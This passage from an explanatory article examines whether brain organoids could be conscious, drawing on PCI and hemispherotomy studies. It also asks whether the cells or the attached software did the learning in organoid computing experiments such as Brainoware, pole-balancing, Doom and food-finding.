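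Organoids, like the Pong cultures, have far too many cells for anyone to calculate their Φ. *Human brain slice cultures* argues that even slices of mature human brain, kept alive after surgery, probably have a very low Φ compared with an intact brain. The theory remains controversial. In results published in *Nature* in 2025, a collaboration that tested the theory on 256 people did not find the sustained synchrony it had predicted at the back of the cortex. Some predictions of global workspace theory, the main rival in the test, also failed.

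Other theories require more of isolated tissue, and a few rule it out:

| Theory | What isolated tissue would need |
|---|---|
| Integrated information | Enough causal unity, with no need for senses or a minimum size |
| Global workspace | Sudden, widespread broadcasting of signals, through something equivalent to the brain's frontal and parietal circuits |
| Higher-order theories | A subsystem that represents the tissue's own states |
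| Temporo-spatial theory | Input from a body and surroundings, which isolated tissue lacks by definition |
| Theories that include body and world in the basis of consciousness | Nothing would be enough, because a necessary part is missing |

The table helps explain why Bayne's two papers are consistent with each other. In 2020, he and his colleagues noted that theories which locate consciousness entirely in the brain all allow for islands of awareness. In 2024, he and Croxford argued that an organoid lacks the representations that most of those theories require.

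Scientists based nearly all of the theories in the table on adults with typical brains who could describe their experiences. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* warns that the features that accompany consciousness in such people may not be the ones that matter in tissue that developed differently.

### What organoids share with a fetal brain

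Wood and colleagues' argument that organoids could become conscious doesn't depend on a particular theory of consciousness. Scientists give an organoid nutrients and something to grow on, and its cells follow the genetic program that in the womb leads to a conscious brain. If the tissue keeps maturing, Wood and colleagues see no reason why consciousness should be the one function it never develops. They also think sceptics are inconsistent, because many value organoids as faithful models of the developing brain yet exclude a function that, on Wood and colleagues' account, the real brain acquires partway through development. Biologists once doubted that human brain development could happen outside an embryo, until organoids showed that it could.

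The charge of inconsistency isn't very strong. A model can match the original in the ways that make it useful and still lack much of the rest, just as a wind-tunnel model of an aircraft has the right shape but can't take off. The genetic program also relies on signals from neighbouring tissue, and organoids mostly don't receive them. Wood and colleagues accept that present organoids have no cerebellum and no cortex with two matching halves. Their argument works better as a warning about future tissue, and its urgency depends on what organoids can already do. Researchers have measured several quite different kinds of resemblance between organoids and brains.

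**Responding to light.** In 2017 Quadrato and colleagues reported brain organoids that had survived for more than nine months, according to *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*. Some cells resembled the light-detecting cells of the retina and contained proteins that respond to light, and shining light on the tissue changed its activity. By eight months the neurons had grown structures like the small spines on which mature neurons receive signals. Fine silicon electrodes picked up the neurons' electrical spikes and showed that some cells directly excited others.

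The organoids resemble a brain in their cell types, synapses and basic response to light, but seeing requires more. In a person, the retina's signals pass through the thalamus to a cortex that compares them across space and time. Lavazza and Massimini noted in 2018 that nobody had yet shown thalamic cells exciting cortical ones in an organoid, which would be the simplest version of that circuit. They still thought the light response might mean experimenters could send an organoid signals that "might trigger simple sensations", which goes well beyond what the experiment measured.

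**Brain waves like those of premature babies.** Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids*, recorded from cortical organoids on electrode arrays for ten months. The neurons fired together in bursts about every 20 seconds, and by six months they had developed a rhythm of two to three cycles per second, according to Discover's *Brainwaves in Organoids?*. The researchers then trained a statistical model on scalp recordings from 39 premature babies to estimate a baby's age from features such as how often bursts occurred and how long the quiet periods between them lasted. When they applied the model to the organoid recordings, its estimates followed the organoids' real age fairly well from about 25 weeks in culture onwards.

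The university announced this under the headline *Machine Learning Algorithm Can't Distinguish These Lab Mini-Brains from Preemie Babies* (Buschman). The headline was misleading, because the model had to estimate age, not tell babies from organoids. The result shows that the timing of activity changes similarly as both kinds of tissue get older, but not that the activity comes from similar circuits. The babies' recordings came from a whole brain, through the skull, while the organoid recordings came from a few millimetres of tissue lying on the electrodes.

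The shared pattern is also rather simple. *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability* (Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues, 2026) describes activity in a premature baby's cortex as large bursts separated by relative quiet. In adults, alternation between bursts and silence is a sign of very deep anaesthesia or coma. Isolated cortex behaves similarly. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers cut slabs of animal cortex off from the rest of the brain. Slabs of 10 by 6 millimetres became active only once every 10 to 33 seconds, and the organoids' 20-second interval falls in the middle of that range. Slabs of 30 by 20 millimetres produced a steady slow wave of about one cycle per second, as the cortex does in dreamless sleep. The organoids' bursts may therefore reflect how small, isolated pieces of cortex behave more than how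 close the organoids are to a newborn's mind.

Another reason for caution is that laboratories can't easily reproduce each other's electrical recordings. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Organoids*, report that the results depend heavily on how each group grows and measures its tissue.

In 2025, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford described in *Nature* a four-part assembloid that models a route for touch and pain. When the group applied irritating chemicals to the sensory neurons at one end, activity spread through the other parts. The four parts also fired in synchrony without stimulation. When the group removed a sodium channel that people need to feel pain, the synchrony broke down. A variant of the channel's gene that causes extreme pain in people made the parts synchronise too much.

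This assembloid is the closest laboratory match so far to a circuit involved in suffering. *Advances in patient-derived brain organoid models and emerging ethical questions* (2026), an editorial, says the assembloid brings together the "essential components" of the pathway. But a signal can travel along this pathway without the person feeling pain. Under a general anaesthetic, a surgical patient's nerves keep sending damage signals towards the brain, and the patient feels nothing. The assembloid lacks both the brainstem systems that keep a cortex awake and the other regions of cortex that make pain unpleasant as well as detectable.

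In 2025, Annie Kathuria's group at Johns Hopkins University separately grew cortical tissue, tissue like that found further back in the brain, and rudimentary blood vessels, then fused them into a multi-region organoid. It had six to seven million neurons, and its regions were electrically active and began to respond as a network. The group found that it contained about 80% of the cell types present in early fetal brain development and compared it to the brain of a 40-day-old fetus.

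Wood and colleagues apply their argument only to tissue like this, because several theories require communication between regions. But 40 days is very early. The connections between thalamus and cortex that many scientists consider necessary for feeling pain form in fetuses at roughly 24 to 28 weeks. The oldest organoids have matured further, with gene activity that matches fetal tissue of up to 24 weeks, but most model a single region. Nobody has yet grown tissue with the regions of Kathuria's organoid, the wiring of Pașca's assembloid and the maturity of Quadrato's eight-month-old neurons.

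### Measuring the complexity of a response

All these findings compare organoids with something that develops into a conscious brain. A more direct approach is to look in organoids for a measurable property that distinguishes conscious from unconscious people. The leading candidate is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which Massimini and others developed for patients who can't respond. It doesn't require the patient to hear an instruction, move or have working senses.

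The test tracks how activity spreads after a jolt to the cortex. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, which used the index to follow patients' treatment, describes the main steps:

1. A magnetic coil against the head delivers a pulse that makes a patch of cortex fire.
2. Electrodes on the scalp, 62 of them in that study, record the response for 300 milliseconds.
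3. Software estimates where in the cortex the activity occurred and makes a table of places and moments. It enters 1 where the response was clearly above the background and 0 everywhere else.
4. A compression algorithm counts how many different pieces it needs to rebuild the table.

The algorithm reads the table from the start and ends a piece as soon as the next symbol makes a run it can't copy from earlier in the sequence. Three invented rows, each with eight 1s and eight 0s, show the effect:

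| Kind of response | Row, split into pieces | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One burst, then silence | 1 · 11111110 · 0000000 | 3 |
| A regular rhythm | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| A varied pattern | 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 0101 · 1100 · 1 | 7 |

Larger tables contain more pieces simply because they are larger, so the index corrects for size:

PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

Here c is the number of pieces, L is the number of entries in the table, and H measures how evenly the entries divide into 1s and 0s. H equals 1 when half are 1s. The correction is meant for tables with many thousands of entries, so it wouldn't work for the short rows above. For a large random table, the result is close to 1.

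An unconscious brain can get a low score in two ways. If its regions have stopped communicating, the response stays near the coil and most of the table is empty. If they communicate but all do the same thing, the response is large but repetitive. A high score requires activity that reaches many places and differs between them, which is roughly the condition for consciousness in integrated information theory. But PCI doesn't measure Φ. An accurate computer simulation of a cortex would produce the same table and score as the real one, yet according to integrated information theory, a simulation on an ordinary computer isn't conscious.

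The index works well in people. In 2016, Casarotto and colleagues tested it on 150 people who could report on their experience, either at the time or afterwards. A cut-off of 0.31 separated every conscious condition, including dreaming and ketamine, from every unconscious one. In earlier patients, scores had ranged from 0.19 to 0.31 in the vegetative state and from 0.32 to 0.49 in the minimally conscious state, in which people show slight or intermittent signs of awareness. Casarotto's group then applied the same cut-off to new patients and found high scores in about 95% of those who were minimally conscious.

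### Why the score doesn't transfer to a dish

Casarotto's group also tested 43 vegetative patients, and nine of them scored above the cut-off. These nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong, and nobody could ask them which was true. An organoid's score would be even harder to interpret. The vegetative patients at least had human brains that had once been conscious, like those of the 150 people in the benchmark. No organoid has ever reported an experience, so there is nothing to check its score against.

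The score would also mean something different for a culture. Cortical Labs' machine has 59 electrodes, almost as many as the 62 on the patients' scalps, so an engineer could already run much the same calculation on a culture. But each scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of many millions of neurons, and a complex table shows that distant regions of the cortex affect one another in different ways. Each electrode under the culture covers only a few thousand neurons, in a patch of tissue a few millimetres wide. A score of 0.4 from the culture would show variety on a much smaller scale than the human test measures.

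Experiments on slices of animal cortex show how this could mislead. In 2017 D'Andola and colleagues adapted the index to such slices, which produced slow, sleep-like waves by default and gave simple responses. Drugs that weakened the slow waves made the responses more complex, much as waking up does in a person. The experiment suggests that complexity can rise in tissue too small and incomplete to be a serious candidate for consciousness. The title of the University of Liège's reply to the 2020 paper, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, refers to this problem.

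Bayne and colleagues point out that a test built for humans could also miss consciousness in an organoid, if it existed, because that consciousness might involve quite different patterns of activity from those in a human brain. They are still fairly optimistic that a suitable test can be found. Scientists had to develop reliable thermometers before they understood what heat was, and did so by extending each instrument a little beyond the range where they already trusted it. Lavazza and Massimini propose extending PCI in a similar way, from adults in various states to newborns, other primates, rodents and finally organoids.

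Even a trustworthy index wouldn't show what an experience was like. Ketamine can produce both blissful and terrifying dreams, and a high score doesn't distinguish between them. So PCI is a possible test for consciousness but not for sentience. Lavazza and Massimini suggest that a conscious organoid might feel discomfort like that of patients in altered states, but PCI couldn't show whether it did. They add that researchers couldn't simply anaesthetise the organoid, since that would change the activity they wanted to study.

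### Human cortex that surgeons have disconnected

The best evidence about isolated human tissue comes from hemispherotomy, an operation that disconnects a damaged hemisphere to stop seizures, usually in children. Surgeons cut the hemisphere's connections to the thalamus, the brainstem and the other hemisphere. The patient wakes up and can talk about their experiences using the connected half. The disconnected half is living human cortex with almost no way to receive or send signals, although in some patients a link to the sense of smell survives.

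In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) examined scalp recordings from ten children before and after surgery that disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. The children lay awake for the second recordings, 7 to 35 months after the operation. The researchers removed all signs of epileptic activity and analysed at least three minutes of the remaining data.

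They measured the power of slow waves, below two cycles per second, and the spectral exponent. Slow rhythms have more power than fast ones in any brain recording, and the exponent describes how quickly power falls as frequency rises. With an exponent of −1, activity at 10 cycles per second has a tenth of the power of activity at 1 cycle per second, and with an exponent of −2 it has a hundredth. Sleep and anaesthesia make the exponent more negative, but it stays near waking levels in people who are dreaming on ketamine.

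After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children, while the connected side didn't change significantly. Colombo and colleagues compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children who had napped in a clinic. The exponent in the connected cortex matched that of the healthy children when they were awake. In the disconnected cortex, it fell between the values for the two deepest stages of dreamless sleep, and in nine of the ten patients it lay outside the waking range. The disconnected half of the brain seemed to be in something like deep sleep while the other half was awake, in some cases years after the operation.

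The slow waves in the disconnected cortex were smaller and longer than those in normal sleep, and there were no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. Similar small waves tend to precede reports of no experience when researchers wake people from sleep. Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced.

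Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned the brains of 26 people who had had the operation and 24 healthy people. In eight of the patients, the disconnected side had little enough damage to analyse. There the researchers found the default-mode network, a group of regions that become active together when people daydream or remember. They consider this network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. The disconnected side had lost the normal pattern in which other regions become quieter as the network becomes more active. The researchers suggest that any consciousness there may be weaker than in ordinary waking life.

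The two results don't really conflict. The scanner tracks slow changes in blood oxygen, and as Colombo and colleagues point out, the default-mode network can also persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma. Finding it in the hemisphere therefore gives little reason to think the hemisphere is conscious, though it does remove one reason to think it isn't. The electrical recordings are more informative because slow waves reflect moments when many neurons stop firing, which interrupts the kind of complex exchange that PCI measures.

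Sleep-like activity doesn't prove unconsciousness either. In studies that repeatedly woke people from so-called dreamless sleep, they reported a dream after between 12% and 45% of awakenings. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while fully awake. Scalp electrodes can also miss small areas of waking activity deeper in the brain. The activity in the children's damaged hemispheres was already a little slow before surgery, so the operation may not explain all of the slowing.

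The disconnected cortex had developed in a body and received years of sensory input, so it met Croxford and Bayne's requirement about history. It was also far larger and better organised than any organoid, yet it still fell into slow waves. The connected hemisphere had lost its links to the other half of the cortex but stayed awake, which suggests that input from below the cortex made the difference. Some Guillain-Barré patients who lose most of their sensation and all of their movement, but keep their brainstem and thalamus, remain vividly conscious. These cases suggest that isolated cortex goes to sleep because it lacks activating signals, not because it lacks sensory input.

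This counts against the idea that cortical tissue will become conscious on its own if it grows large enough. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a more complete assembloid might. If the activating signals only trigger consciousness, as lightning starts a fire, researchers could supply them using drugs, electrodes or an added piece of brainstem tissue.

### What would raise or lower the probability

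The next informative experiment is probably to measure the complexity of responses in patients' disconnected hemispheres. Bauer's and Colombo's groups both recommend this, although Bayne and colleagues warn that stimulating seizure-prone cortex is risky. A high score would suggest that human cortex can stay in a waking state with no body to sense or control, which would raise the probability that isolated tissue can be conscious. The increase would be smaller for organoids, because the hemisphere developed in a child. A low score in every patient would strengthen the case that cortex alone isn't enough for consciousness.

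A change of state would be more convincing evidence of consciousness in an organoid than any single number. Suppose an assembloid with cortex, thalamus and brainstem switched by itself between slow waves and sustained, complex activity. Suppose too that anaesthetics, at the concentrations that make people unconscious, abolished the complex activity while the neurons kept firing at about the same rate, and that the complex activity returned when the drug washed out. This would be evidence of consciousness under several theories, and the tissue would share with human brains a pattern that the mere presence of living neurons could not easily explain. To judge whether the activity was complex enough to matter, researchers would need to compare it with recordings from awake and anaesthetised mice made with the same electrodes.

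The probability would fall if mature, multi-region tissue stayed in bursts and slow waves whatever activating signals it received. It would also fall if complex activity appeared only in tissue that had received structured input from early on, because the history that Croxford and Bayne require would then affect whether such activity develops. This second finding would shift attention from organoids growing undisturbed in an incubator to those that laboratories connect to computers.

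Some high scores would suggest that the index is unreliable, rather than that the tissue is conscious. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of a person's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious, and most scientists think it contributes little to experience. Laboratories can grow cerebellar organoids, which would make a good control. If they scored as high as cortical ones, a high score from tissue in a dish would be very weak evidence of consciousness. A high score from the flat cultures in Cortical Labs' machines would also be a reason to recheck the index before considering whether the cultures are conscious. They have no separate regions to broadcast information between, and of the theories in the table above, only integrated information theory gives much reason to expect experience in them.

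## Whether the cells or the software do the learning

Most claims about what cultured neurons can do are about learning. The best-known case is the culture that improved at Pong in 2022, and other groups have since reported harder tasks and higher scores. In most of these newer systems, at least one program was learning alongside the cells.

Besides the encoder and the decoder, some systems have a program that chooses which pulses to send as feedback. When the score improves, the encoder, the decoder, the feedback program or the connections between the cells must have changed. Researchers can find out which by holding some of these parts fixed while others change, and by testing the system without the cells.

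### Programs that learn to read the tissue

In reservoir computing, only the decoder has to learn. Feng Guo's group at Indiana University Bloomington built the best-known example, Brainoware, in 2023. The group converted recordings of eight people speaking Japanese vowels into pulses and sent them to a human brain organoid. It then trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, to identify the speaker from the organoid's spikes. The classifier gives each electrode's activity a weight for each speaker, adds up the weighted activity and picks the speaker with the highest total.

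Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training, according to *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, a 2026 review. (An earlier review, *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, gives the final figure as 78.0%, plus or minus 5.2 points.) The 51% is presumably what the classifier could achieve with an untrained organoid. The tissue seems to have contributed to the rise, because accuracy didn't improve when Guo's group used a drug to block changes at the synapses.

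Repeated stimulation changed the organoid's connections, and the classifier could then tell its responses apart more easily. Researchers call this unsupervised learning. The organoid received no feedback on whether an answer was right, so nothing steered the changes towards naming speakers.

The Bristol experiment with Braille letters provides less evidence of learning. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) don't claim any in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, which they describe as a study of encoding and decoding, not a direct test of learning. A robot slid a touch sensor across each of the 26 letters ten times at each of five depths, which gave 1,300 recordings. Fixed rules divided the sensor into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid, and turned the touch in each region into electrical pulses. For example, more touch events meant more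 pulses, and longer contact meant longer pulses. The software counted spikes at each electrode for half a second, and a classifier learned to name the letter from the eight counts.

Guessing would be right about 4% of the time, compared with 61% for one organoid and 83% for three. Liu and colleagues also gave the same kind of classifier the pulses themselves, without an organoid, and it scored 82%. Sending the signal through one organoid therefore lost much of the information, and pooling three organoids recovered it. That is about the best result possible, since an organoid can't add information about a letter that the pulses don't contain. It can only rearrange the information so that a simple program reads it more easily, which here improved accuracy by at most one percentage point.

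Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids made the system more robust. When they corrupted half of the channels with random noise, accuracy stayed at 83% with three organoids but fell to 55% when the classifier read the pulses directly. With missing data, the scores were 72% and 59%. However, they added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the tissue never received a noisy signal to clean up. The classifier also had three sets of counts to compare with the organoids, but only one set of pulses without them. A fairer comparison would give the classifier three separately corrupted copies of the pulses, or corrupt the pulses before they reached the tissue.

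A test of learning can use a trained decoder if the decoder stops changing before the feedback begins. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, tried this on a CL1 culture rented over the internet. They shrank images of handwritten 0s and 1s to 16 pixels, sent each pixel to its own electrode and trained a decoder on the culture's responses. They then froze the decoder and showed the culture 1,000 more digits over about three hours, giving it a tenth of a second of rapid pulses after each correct answer and four seconds of slow pulses after each wrong one.

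They compared five combinations of encoder and decoder. Once the feedback began, the accuracy of four fell by 4 to 24 percentage points, and two of these ended close to the 50% expected from guessing. The fifth, which used short bursts of pulses, rose from 91.9% to 95.6%. That was the best result from 55 sessions with variants of the method, all on one culture, so it may be partly due to luck. With four kinds of image, accuracy was 50.6%, where guessing would give 25%.

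The feedback may still have had an effect despite the losses. Living tissue drifts, so a frozen decoder becomes less accurate over time. Feedback might even have changed the culture a good deal, in ways that made its responses harder for that decoder to interpret.

### Plasticity without a task

Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and their colleagues at Johns Hopkins avoided the problem of trained software by studying organoids without giving them a task. In 2025 they reported that human neural organoids switch on genes that neurons use to store memories. They also stimulated the tissue with short bursts several times a second, a pattern that neuroscientists often use to strengthen synapses. Some connections became stronger and others weaker, and some of the changes lasted.

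The group described these abilities as building blocks of learning and memory, which is fair. The organoids have the cellular machinery that animals use to learn, but the experiments gave them no right answer to learn. That machinery is enough for some purposes, such as safety testing. *Towards learning and memory risk assessment with human brain organoids* (Mohapatra, Alam El Din and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, proposes using organoids to find out which chemicals damage learning and memory. A substance that stopped synapses from changing would be worrying even if the tissue had never played a game.

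### A coach for the organoid

In another experiment, the program that learned was the one that chose the feedback. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, used organoids grown from mouse stem cells. A first version appeared in 2024 and the final paper in *Cell Reports* in 2026. The task was a standard engineering test in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright, much as a person balances a ruler on one palm. The cart and pole were simulated.

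The 2024 version describes the procedure:

1. The researchers record the organoid's spontaneous activity to locate individual neurons.
2. They stimulate each neuron 50 times and note which others respond.
3. They choose two neurons to receive the pole's angle, as a rate of pulses, and two whose firing pushes the cart. They prefer neurons with strong connections between them.
4. The organoid controls the cart until the pole tilts by more than 16 degrees, which ends the attempt.
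5. If the last five attempts were shorter on average than the last 20, a program stimulates some of the 5 to 12 other neurons that the researchers have set aside for training. Otherwise it does nothing.

In the "adaptive" condition, a reinforcement-learning program chose which pair of training neurons to stimulate. It kept a value for each pair, raising it if balancing times improved after the pair was stimulated and lowering it if the times got worse. Ash Robbins compared the program to an artificial coach.

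The group tested 16 organoids, mostly in 15-minute cycles with 45 minutes of rest between them. A cycle counted as proficient if the organoid's better attempts lasted more than 20.5 seconds. The researchers based that threshold on the top 1% of results from the best random controller in simulation.

| Training | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random groups of five neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
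| Pairs chosen by the program, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Pairs chosen by the program, in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

The rules for encoding the angle and moving the cart were fixed, and the coach sent nothing while the pole was up, so if an organoid balanced the pole for longer, its own responses had probably changed. But the software held the record of which pulses had helped. It was like a piano tuner who tries adjustments and keeps the ones that sound better, leaving the piano in tune for a while. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) quotes Keith Hengen, a biologist outside the project, who says that "the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue itself". The experiment supports this if he means that the tissue can change in useful ways, but the program determined the direction of the change.

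The size of the coach's effect is less certain than the headline figures suggest. UC Santa Cruz compares 46% for adaptive training with 4.5% for random training, which closely match the last and second rows of the table. In the 2024 version, the cycles in the last row came from separate experiments that used only adaptive training. In experiments that alternated between conditions, the figures were 22.8% for adaptive training and 4.4% for random training, still a fivefold difference. Random training also stimulated five neurons at a time and adaptive training two, so the conditions differed in more than the choice of neurons. A better control would stimulate random pairs.

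If an organoid never balanced the pole for more than ten seconds in its first cycle, the experimenters picked different neurons to connect to the task. The strength of the direct connections, measured before training, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the best performance between experiments. Much of an organoid's success therefore depended on its existing wiring and on how well the experimenters had chosen the neurons.

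The improvement was also gone after 45 minutes of rest, and UC Santa Cruz quotes Robbins as calling the result short-term learning. David Haussler, another of the researchers, suspects that lasting improvement will need organoids with several of the brain regions that animals use to learn.

### Doom

In early 2026, Cortical Labs showed 200,000 neurons playing Doom. Brett Kagan described their behaviour in Scientific American as "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning". The character wandered the corridors, fired at enemies and died often. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote the software for a hackathon that the company organised with Stanford University, and published the code.

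Two programs in the system, the encoder and the decoder, can learn. In *doom-neuron*, the notes that accompany the code, Cole explains that the encoder is an artificial neural network. It receives the screen image and the distances to nearby walls, then sets the strength and frequency of the pulses and selects the electrodes that deliver them. A standard reinforcement-learning method trains it by trying variations and making the ones that lead to higher rewards more likely. The decoder chooses an action by multiplying the spike counts by a set of weights, which by default can also change. The cells receive their own feedback pulses, which depend on the rewards.

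The journalist Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, points to a comment in the code which says that the CL1 "performs NO computation". It delivers pulses and returns spike counts, while the game and both trained programs run on another computer. (The comment refers to the machine's own software and leaves open what the cells compute.)

Cole noticed during development that a larger decoder tended to start playing the game by itself. He therefore used the simplest kind and removed its constant term, which could have made it favour an action such as shooting, regardless of what the cells did. He also built in two tests, one that replaces the spike counts with random numbers and one that replaces them with zeros. He reports no learning in either test and concludes that "the CL1 is doing the learning".

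The tests don't support that conclusion. With zeros as input and no constant term, the decoder's output is the same at every moment, so it couldn't learn no matter what the cells were like. With random numbers as input, it receives no information about the game. Both results show that information has to pass through the spikes to reach the decoder. Unplugging a game controller's cable would also stop a player from improving, even though the cable doesn't learn. The encoder might have learned to send pulses that made the right neurons fire, while the neurons responded as they always had.

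An experiment without any neurons shows that this is a real possibility. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, ran Cole's code with software in place of a living culture. In 451 of the runs, on a powerful graphics processor, he counted how often the character scored above a threshold that meant it had survived for longer than usual. It did so 27% of the time with the signal intact, 7% with random numbers and 8% with zeros. Buntz infers that the decoder wasn't playing alone, and he acknowledges that his test can't show whether living neurons learn. The numbers imply something more awkward for the demonstration. There were no cells in any of these runs, so if the intact runs did better because something had learned, it was the software. A similar gap in a system that does contain cells would therefore not show that the cells had learned. (The results also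 varied a lot between runs, and the character never killed anything.)

Cole's better evidence is that the score kept improving after he froze the encoder. But he gives no figures and doesn't say whether he also froze the decoder. If he didn't, the decoder could have produced the improvement.

Scientific American reported that the combined system did better than the learning algorithm alone, also without giving figures. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* accepts that the cells seem to have learned something but says the AI might have played better without them. Running the system with both programs frozen and publishing the scores would help settle the question. Until then, the Doom demonstration shows that Cortical Labs can connect a culture to a complicated game, but it is weak evidence about what the culture learned.

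### Twelve settings out of 1,296

In their food-finding experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder fixed during each trial. They also delivered the pulses at equal distances from the three regions that represented moves, so any link between a pulse rate and the correct region had to come from the culture.

The software played a large part before the final trials, because the researchers had to find pulses that worked. They tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as the highest and lowest pulse rates and the strength and width of each pulse. They ran these on 16 cultures for 30 moves at a time, then tested the best 64 on ten other cultures, repeating each one four times. Half of these cultures made 150 moves in a row, and the other half made them in five episodes of 30, with two minutes of rest between episodes. After about 4,000 hours of play in all, they kept 12 combinations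 that consistently did better than the baselines.

Their most direct measure of learning is how often the culture's move matched the smell, for instance by turning left when the food was to the left. Random choices would match a third of the time. The results from the five-episode trials were:

| Recordings | Episode 1 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 39% | 53% |
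| Best 5% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Best 10% | 35% | 38% | 42% |
| Worst 1% | 21% | 18% | 16% |
| Best 1%, with the three regions' labels shuffled | 32% | 32% | 29% |
| Chips with no cells | 7% | 9% | 9% |

The electronics weren't solving the task, since the chips without cells scored far below a third. Their scores were perhaps that low because a chip with hardly any spikes keeps choosing the same move. Cultures with the worst settings got slightly worse over time while the empty chips stayed flat, which suggests that the stimulation was changing the tissue in ways that didn't help.

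The researchers replayed the recordings with shuffled labels, as if each region stood for a different move. In most versions the upward trend disappeared, but when they swapped only left and right, about two-thirds of it remained. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute the learning mainly to the move forward. The cultures had become better at going straight ahead at the right moments, and had learned less about telling left from right.

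### The effect of picking winners

The large search makes these results harder to interpret. If 1,000 people each try to predict 30 coin tosses, about eight of them will get at least 22 right by chance. Anyone who looked only at those eight would think they had a real ability to predict coin tosses. Similarly, the best 1% of settings will include some that scored well by chance.

Luck of this kind should raise the scores in all five episodes about equally, so it doesn't easily explain why scores rose between episodes. But among the best 1%, matching was no better in episode 4 than in episode 1, and nearly all of the improvement came in the final episode. A few lucky final episodes could greatly affect such a small group. The best 10% are more reassuring because they improved in both of the last two episodes, though only half as much overall.

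Shuffling the labels doesn't solve the selection problem. The researchers picked the recordings because they scored well with the correct labels. If some of those scores were high by chance, they would fall after shuffling even if no culture had learned anything.

Zhou and colleagues identified the 64 settings in one set of cultures and say that learning reappeared when they applied them to different cultures in different sessions. This gives better protection against luck. To rule out luck in the final choice of 12 settings, they would need to fix those settings in advance and report every result from a new batch of cultures.

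Two features of the design also make the rise over episodes harder to interpret. Food appeared in the same places in the same order each time, so a culture could have scored better by repeating a series of moves, although the matching measure partly controls for this. The rest between trials was as short as the rest between episodes, so pulses from one trial might still have been affecting a culture at the start of the next.

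Most of the researchers work for Cortical Labs, which has a strong commercial interest in showing that its cultures learn. The paper's data and code had not yet been released when it appeared. The paper does include results that weaken its case, such as the swap of left and right. The Dresden group, which is independent of the company, got poor results when it encoded information as a pulse rate, as Zhou and colleagues did. The tasks differ too much for this to count as a failed replication, but it suggests that learning on these machines depends heavily on finding the right settings.

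### A race against a beginner

The small artificial network that Zhou and colleagues' cultures outscored was a deep Q-network, a common reinforcement-learning program. It estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring, usually makes the move with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates as rewards arrive. The researchers tried about 9,500 versions to find a strong one. With equal numbers of moves, the best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the program in the single long episode and 1.25 times as much in the five short ones. They also scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much, respectively, as a baseline that replayed spontaneous neural activity.

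The program needed at least 20 episodes to match the score the cultures reached after five. With up to 1,000 episodes, it reached about 75% of the maximum reward. Nobody knows how high the cultures would have scored with more episodes, because their scores were still rising when the trials stopped.

The result compares how quickly two learners improve in their first 150 moves, and deep Q-networks learn slowly at first. They have to adjust many connected numbers from experience, which helps in games with millions of possible screens. The food-finding task has three possible signals and three possible moves. A program could keep a table of nine numbers, one for each combination of signal and move, and update a number whenever it tried that combination. It could try each combination ten times in 90 moves.

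Zhou and colleagues left out methods of this kind, saying that they don't capture the complex learning dynamics of biological and artificial networks. That is reasonable for a comparison of networks, but it means the cultures beat a program badly suited to a task this small. The result doesn't support the broader claim that living neurons learn from fewer examples than computers do. The comparison would be more informative if it included the nine-number table or used a task too complicated for such a table.

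### What the cells have learned so far

The systems differ mainly in how much of the surrounding software was allowed to learn:

| System | Software that learned | Most useful comparison | Evidence that the tissue changed in a helpful way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainoware | Decoder | Drug that blocks changes at synapses | Accuracy rose from 51% to 78%, but not with the drug |
| Braille letters | Decoder | Classifier without an organoid | None, and the researchers didn't look for any |
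| Digits on a CL1 | Decoder, before feedback began | Accuracy before feedback | A gain of 3.7 points in the best of 55 sessions |
| Pole balancing | Program that chose the training pulses | Random training and no training | 22.8% of cycles proficient, against 4.4% with random training |
| Doom | Encoder and, by default, decoder | Spikes replaced with noise or zeros | A claim without figures |
| Food finding | None during a trial | Chips without cells, shuffled labels | Matching moves rose from 39% to 53% with the best settings |

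The pole-balancing and food-finding experiments are the best evidence that the cells themselves learn, and the Pong experiment supports them. Together they make it likely that electrical feedback can change neural tissue within minutes so that it performs better on a simple task, even when the encoder and decoder stay fixed. Most neuroscientists would call this learning. The change is small and depends on carefully chosen pulses. Where researchers have checked whether it lasts, it has mostly vanished within an hour or by the next day.

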